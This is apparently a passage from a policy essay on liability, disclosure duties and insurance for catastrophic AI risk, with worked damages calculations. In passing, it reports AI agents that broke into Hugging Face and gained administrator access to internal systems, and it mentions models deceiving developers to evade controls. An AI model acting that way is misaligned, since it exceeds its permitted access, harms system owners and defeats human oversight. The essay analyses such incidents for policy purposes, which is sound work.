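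Excessive awards make concealment harder to deter. If juries overestimated the danger tenfold, the award for the same incident would be $200 billion. A developer with $100 billion would lose everything by disclosing the incident and could lose no more if someone discovered it later, so no fine could persuade it to come forward. If juries underestimated the danger tenfold, the award would be $2 billion, and a $6 billion penalty would be enough to deter concealment.

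Incidents with an outside victim are difficult to hide, because the victim has its own records and its own reasons to speak. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in by itself, and that OpenAI did not learn its agents were responsible until about a week later. But California's complaint also describes agents that gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Such an attack could reveal just as much about the risk of catastrophe, but the only victim is the company that would have to report it. Near-miss awards would not cover these incidents, because nobody outside the company has suffered a loss.

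### Reporting duties and protection for disclosure

A legal duty to report could cover incidents with no outside victim. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have had to qualify under a separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far too little to make a developer reveal something that would cost it $20 billion.

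Enforcing even these duties may be contentious. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the California law in connection with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that OpenAI disputed the claim. The federal government has since made a broader demand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Eastland notes that the task force did not specify the consequences for companies that fail to do so.

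Making incidents harder to hide would help more than raising fines. If the chance of discovery rose from 25% to 75%, the penalty needed in the example would fall from $60 billion to about $6.7 billion. Protecting employees who report incidents would raise that chance, as would the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators if they had access to the developer's logs.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally conduct or review those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. For the July break-in, OpenAI commissioned an independent 91-page report from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.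 But Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, a period that excluded the warning sign on June 27. Investigators who need the developer's permission for access are a weak safeguard against concealment.

Lawmakers could instead protect developers that come forward. In aviation, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of civil suits for damages, although plaintiffs can use its investigators' factual reports. An AI law could similarly keep logs of what the agents did available to victims without treating a developer's analysis of why they did it as an admission of fault.

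Keeping developers' risk analyses out of court would encourage developers to look for problems, but it has a bigger drawback in near-miss cases than in ordinary ones. A jury setting damages for a catastrophe that never happened would badly need the developer's own risk estimates, which it couldn't see. A government expert could review the protected analyses and give the court a separate estimate, though developers would then be less confident that disclosure was safe.

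A discount for prompt disclosure would preserve the evidence. A developer with a 25% chance of being discovered would do equally well by disclosing if disclosure cut the award against it by three quarters. But if the full award stayed at $20 billion, the discount would cut k to 0.25. To keep the price accurate, the full award would have to be $80 billion and the discounted award $20 billion. That is the same as adding a $60 billion penalty for concealment, and legislators would find it just as hard to justify.

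Another weakness of a duty to disclose known incidents is that a developer can avoid it by not monitoring its agents. OpenAI could not have reported the break-in during the week it did not know about it. The duty therefore needs a companion rule that requires developers to monitor their tests and keep the logs, and that penalizes missing records as well as hidden ones.

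## Should awards lean high or low when the risk is uncertain?

Better records of near misses would narrow the range of reasonable risk estimates, but a jury would still have to choose a number within it. Suppose three equally credible experts put the chance that a release causes a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.2% and 5%. The expected harm is $100 million, $2 billion or $50 billion, respectively. The middle estimate is the same $2 billion as in Weil's clinical trial, but the mean of the three is about $17.4 billion. Whether an award leans high or low depends on which figure counts as neutral, and these two candidates differ almost ninefold.

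### Why the mean is neutral for care

In the earlier illustration, each additional $139 million of care halves the expected harm, however large that harm was to begin with. The developer has to choose its precautions before anyone knows which expert is right. If it spends x million dollars, the cost to society, averaged over the three estimates, is

x + 17,367 × e^(−x/200).

The best level of care depends only on the mean of the separate estimates. It is 200 × ln(17,367/200), or about $893 million, and a strictly liable developer spends that amount if its expected payment follows the mean.

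| Estimate behind the award | Care | Expected harm remaining | Extra cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, $100 million | 0 | 17,367 | 16,274 |
| Middle, $2 billion | 461 | 1,737 | 1,104 |
| Mean, $17.4 billion | 893 | 200 | 0 |
| Highest, $50 billion | 1,104 | 69 | 81 |

The last three columns are in millions of dollars, and the harm is an average over the three experts.

Basing awards on the mean risk estimate instead of the middle one wastes $423 million if the lowest estimate is right and $255 million if the middle one is. If the highest is right, it saves almost $4 billion. Underestimates do more damage than overestimates here, but the mean already accounts for this because the highest estimate pulls it far above the middle one. Adding a safety margin on top of the mean would count the same danger twice.

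This result holds only if precautions work equally well whichever expert is right, which may not be true for AI. Suppose the 5% estimate describes a system that could defeat any safeguard its developer might build. Extra care would then prevent no harm if that estimate were right, and the best level of care would fall to about $251 million. The 5% estimate would still count in full against releasing the system at all.

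### A valuable release that the mean would stop

The developer with $900 million in profit would cancel its release if awards followed the mean, because it would spend $893 million on care and expect to pay another $200 million in damages, for a total of $1,093 million. But the release would also bring other people $5 billion in benefits, so society would be about $4.8 billion better off even with the risk counted at its full mean. A subsidy of about $193 million, the remedy Weil prefers for benefits a developer isn't paid for, would be enough for the release to go ahead.

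Without a subsidy, a lower award does better in this case. If the award is based on the middle estimate, the developer takes too little care but still releases, and society gains $3.7 billion instead of nothing. The best award is the largest one at which the developer still releases, which is based on expected harm of about $6.6 billion. The developer then spends $700 million on care, and society gains nearly $4.7 billion, only $132 million less than with a subsidy and an award based on the mean.

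A court could not easily find that figure, because it depends on the developer's profit. The same discount would also lower awards for systems with no external benefits. If the $900 million release had none, an award based on $6.6 billion would let it go ahead at a net loss to society of $324 million, and one based on $2 billion would raise the loss to $1.3 billion. External benefits can therefore justify an award below the mean, but only where someone has shown that they exist and no subsidy is available.

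### Reasons to lean higher

Cass Sunstein, who worked on the jury experiments, proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophes in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argued that special measures against a catastrophic worst case can make sense when nobody can assign it a reliable probability, as long as regulators consider what the measures cost. The strictest form of this reasoning means planning for the worst credible estimate. Basing an award on that estimate, $50 billion, rather than on the mean would cost society only $81 million more through its effect on care. But it would stop every release that earns less than about $1.3 billion, including some with large external benefits.

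Irreversibility is a more precise reason for caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that starting an irreversible project forfeits the value of what people could learn by waiting. Suppose a system would earn $1.2 billion and has no external benefits. Releasing it now, with the level of care that is best for the mean risk estimate, is worth $107 million. If a year of research would reveal which expert was right, the developer could cancel the release if the highest estimate was correct, and match the level of care to the correct estimate if it was one of the two lower ones. That plan is worth $546 million on average, so waiting gains $439 million before subtracting the cost of the delay.

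Economists call this gain quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax that would correct a decision-maker who ignored the chance to learn. The developer in the example doesn't need an award above the mean to serve as that tax. If it waits and the research shows little danger, its expected payment falls too, so it keeps the whole $439 million. A surcharge would help only if others received part of the gain from waiting, or if the developer feared that a rival would take its market in the meantime. Both are plausible in AI, where competitors could use the same safety research.

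Fisher and Hanemann also stress that irreversibility lowers the net benefit of a project without ruling it out. In their two-period example, immediate development is still right if its benefit in the first period exceeds the expected loss in the second. The OECD notes that delay is worthwhile only when there is more to learn, and that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible. A developer that disbands a research team after a huge award may be unable to reassemble it if the estimate behind the award proves wrong.

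Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, a new technology raises growth in every industry that adopts it, but it may prove to have disastrous uses, after which some industries can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Their worked example uses these figures:

- a 20% initial chance that the technology has disastrous uses
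- an average wait of 20 years before a disaster, if there is one to come
- a 50% chance that an industry using the technology can't give it up
- damage of one to five times an industry's output

Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power. Under these assumptions, after 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen only to about 8%.

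This is a strong case for slow adoption but not for inflating awards. The tax that produces the slow schedule equals the expected damage a company causes but does not bear, which is the same as k = 1. Companies in the model adopt too fast because they ignore part of the damage, and they slow down by the right amount once they pay for all of it.

The schedule also depends on people learning simply by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. Suppose a technology brings $1 billion in benefits in each of two periods but has a 35% chance of also causing $4 billion of damage in each. Using it in the first period loses $400 million on average. But if no damage appears, people can use it safely in the second period. The chance to do so is worth $585 million if they discount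 the second period by 10%, which exceeds the expected first-period loss and makes full adoption worthwhile. If nobody could abandon the technology after learning that it was harmful, the best choice would be not to adopt it.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning by use is a poor way to discover an extinction risk if no clear signal comes before the extinction. Near-miss awards still depend on learning by use, because a near miss can happen only if someone runs the system.

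### Losses above $1 trillion

All three experts assumed a loss of exactly $1 trillion, but the loss could be far larger. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how much this can matter when the probability of a loss shrinks slowly as the loss grows, a pattern known as a fat tail. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion loss, and smaller chances of losses of $10 trillion, $100 trillion, $1,000 trillion and $10,000 trillion. The expected harm depends on how quickly the chances fall:

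| Each tenfold larger loss is | Total expected harm |
|---|---|
| 20 times less likely | $3.9 billion |
| 10 times less likely | $10 billion |
| 5 times less likely | $62 billion |

In the last case, more than half the total comes from the largest loss. No data exist from which a court could determine which row describes AI.

Weitzman's dismal theorem is the extreme form of this argument. As Nordhaus (2010) summarizes it, the expected loss is indefinitely large under certain conditions, and cost-benefit analysis then no longer works. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but found that the theorem's necessary conditions are limited and often do not hold.

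A court could not use an infinite award, and liability for AI doesn't require one. If future generations are left out of the calculation, the harm can't exceed the earlier figure of $80 quadrillion for human extinction. Fat tails are a reason to include the largest losses when estimating the mean, but they don't justify adding a surcharge to a mean that already includes those losses.

### What precaution can cost

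Sunstein also criticizes stronger versions of the precautionary principle, because precautions carry risks of their own. Delaying an AI system might also delay a medicine it would have helped develop. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much danger such gains could justify. In the model, AI raises annual consumption growth from 2% to 10% but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life at six times a person's annual consumption, or about $250,000 for an average American. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

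| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a risk aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because comfortable people gain little from more consumption. Longer lives justify much more risk because they directly offset the risk of death.

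Jones also considers a danger that continues for as long as people use the AI. If the extinction risk is 1% a year and risk aversion is 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. If the risk is 2% a year, the best choice is to stop immediately. Jones made up both risk figures to show how much the answer depends on them.

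The cutoffs in the table vary almost 50-fold even if everyone agrees on how dangerous AI is. A jury that tried to reduce an award to account for AI's benefits to growth and health would have to take a position on the assumptions behind these differences. Faster growth would also increase the harm from a catastrophe, because people value their lives more as they get richer. In Jones's example with 1% annual risk and risk aversion of 2, consumption rises by 57%, but the dollar value of a year of life rises to about 2.6 times its original level.

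The model leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Houlden's extension of Jones's work, allows for a pause and for economic growth without advanced AI. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people give up less by refusing the risk.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safe. The main example assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. With lives valued at $10 million and no weight on future generations, the best level of safety spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19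 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Each run finds the best spending for known assumptions, so the average is not the right amount for a government that doesn't know which assumptions are correct. For example, the best levels of care for the three experts' separate estimates average $522 million, but the best level for someone who doesn't know which estimate is right is $893 million. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety, even under their more conservative assumptions.

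*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a forceful case that delay is harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and aging. Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left and would have 1,400 if the technology succeeded. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%. When safety research can reduce the danger over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and it is longer for people who give less weight to the distant future.

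If each life is valued at $10 million, 170,000 deaths a day amount to a daily loss of $1.7 trillion. A release with a 1% chance of bringing the cures forward by one day would have an expected benefit of $17 billion, nearly enough to offset the mean risk of $17.4 billion. That benefit is at least as speculative as the catastrophe, but a court that charges developers for deaths that might have occurred will find it hard to explain why it ignores the lives a release might save.

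Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations and what living people want, and that most of them would refuse even a small chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a gamble. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim this moral view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible one. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary medical research might also extend lives, which would reduce the harm from waiting. These objections make the 97% figure a poor guide to policy, though the deaths that delay might cause would still matter under almost any moral view.

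Using the mean also makes the award depend heavily on the highest estimate. The 5% estimate accounts for 96% of the $17.4 billion. If the jury gave that estimate a weight of 10% and divided the rest equally between the other two, the mean would fall to $5.9 billion. Including extinction makes the problem worse. A one-in-ten-million chance of an $80 quadrillion loss adds $8 billion to an award, while a one-in-ten-billion chance adds $8 million, and no test of an AI system could distinguish the two probabilities. Plaintiffs would look for an expert who gives the higher estimate.

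Judges could limit this by admitting an estimate only if the expert described how the system might have caused the catastrophe and gave evidence for each step. Leaving future generations out of the award would help too. Shulman and Thornley warn in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that arguments based on the distant future imply that governments should reduce extinction risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which no democratic government could accept. They find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. An award based on the same methods could be large without including the value of trillions of people who may never exist.

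### How standards of proof already lean low

American law already leans against punitive damages. In an ordinary civil case, a plaintiff must show only that a claim is more likely true than not. But many states, including California, require clear and convincing evidence of malice or similar misconduct before a jury can award punitive damages, and Colorado requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts assign no official probabilities to these standards, but lawyers often take clear and convincing evidence to mean about 75%. A court that follows a 75% rule in effect treats a wrongful award as three times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

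A higher standard of proof makes some sense for deciding whether a defendant behaved maliciously, because a mistaken finding labels an innocent company a wrongdoer. But it also reduces the expected payment. If half of the plaintiffs who deserve to win can't meet the standard, awards to the other half would have to double to keep k at 1.

Applying a standard of proof to the risk estimate would do much more damage. Two of the three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% or more, so a jury could find it more likely than not that the risk was at least that high and award $2 billion. Under a 75% standard, the jury could find only that the risk was at least 0.01%, which all three experts accept, and would award $100 million. Measured against the mean, k would be 0.12 in the first case and 0.006 in the second, and in the second case the developer in the illustration would take no care. The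 5% estimate would not affect the award under either standard, although it accounts for nearly all the expected harm.

A statute could prevent this by applying the standard of proof only to what the developer did and telling jurors to average the credible risk estimates. Medical malpractice law has a partial precedent. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed damages proportional to a patient's lost chance of survival, although he would probably have died even with proper treatment. But the patient had died, while a near-miss award would set damages for a disaster that never happened.

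### Designs that make errors cheaper

A high enough cap on awards can protect developers from large overestimates with little downside. Suppose awards follow the mean and a near miss has a 10% chance of happening. A developer that takes the best level of care would owe $2 billion after a near miss, so a cap of $11 billion would not reduce its correct award. If a jury overestimated the danger tenfold, the cap would cut the award from $20 billion to $11 billion.

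A cap that is too low is dangerous. Under an $8 billion cap, the developer with $900 million in profit would release its system without any precautions, as it did in the earlier example when it had only $8 billion in assets. The public would bear $17.4 billion of expected harm in return for $5.9 billion in benefits. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so Trout argues that caps weaken incentives less than they appear to. That argument holds only for caps at or above the company's assets.

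Revising risk estimates regularly would limit how long a mistake lasts. Courts seldom reopen final judgments, so it would be simpler for a public body to publish new estimates every year and for juries to use those in force when the developer released its system. Developers would know the estimates before deciding what to release, and jurors could not raise them in hindsight. A wrong estimate would still distort developers' release decisions for a year.

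Estimates should not fall automatically when nothing has gone wrong. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the right tax falls by about 1.4% in the first year without a disaster if the technology improves by 2.6% a year. If it improves by 3.8%, the tax falls by only 0.2%, because the technology's growing power almost offsets the growing confidence in its safety. AI has been improving much faster than either rate, so the right charge for new systems could rise even during years without an accident.

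Trout's government insurance program would update its fees by repeating the expert survey behind them at regular intervals, perhaps yearly. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's own answers when calculating its fee, so that a developer that understated the danger would lower only its competitors' fees. The program would fine collusion and reward people who reported it. It would also have an expiry date, or require private companies to take over more of the risk as they became able to.

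Part of the revenue would go to safety research through quadratic financing, a matching scheme that favors projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but it would add nothing if one developer gave $4 million. The scheme suits safety research because every developer benefits from the research and would prefer that others pay for it. Even if the fees were too high, some of the excess would go to reducing the danger.

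Developers can also survive annual fees more easily than a single verdict. Trout writes that risk-based insurance premiums draw expected losses forward and spread them over time. A tenfold overestimate would still stop some releases, but it would be less likely to bankrupt a developer that had already taken the right precautions. A drawback is that the fee falls on training runs, while Bostrom's analysis often favors reaching advanced capabilities quickly and pausing just before full deployment. A fee on deployment would fit that strategy better but do less about systems that escape during testing.

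Safety rules can prevent the worst consequences of an award that is too low. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell explained why neither rules nor liability is enough alone. Companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks, which favors liability, but liability fails when a company can't pay for the harm it causes or might never be sued. A rule doesn't depend on the company's assets. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson showed that rules can also correct for uncertainty about what a court will consider negligent. They concluded that when liability also applies, rules should require less than the ideal level of care, because liability will lead companies to do more than the minimum.

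Suppose a rule in the illustration requires the developer to spend $461 million on care, the best level for the middle estimate. If juries base awards on the lowest estimate, the extra cost to society is $1.1 billion, compared with $16.3 billion without the rule. If they use the mean, the rule makes no difference, because the developer already spends more than it requires.

A stricter rule could also allow the release that an award based on the mean would stop. If regulators required $700 million of care and juries used the middle estimate, the developer would expect to pay about $60 million in damages and would keep $140 million of its $900 million profit. Society would gain nearly $4.7 billion without a subsidy. But regulators would need to know roughly how well precautions work, and a rule that required more than $900 million of care would stop the release, just as an excessive award would.
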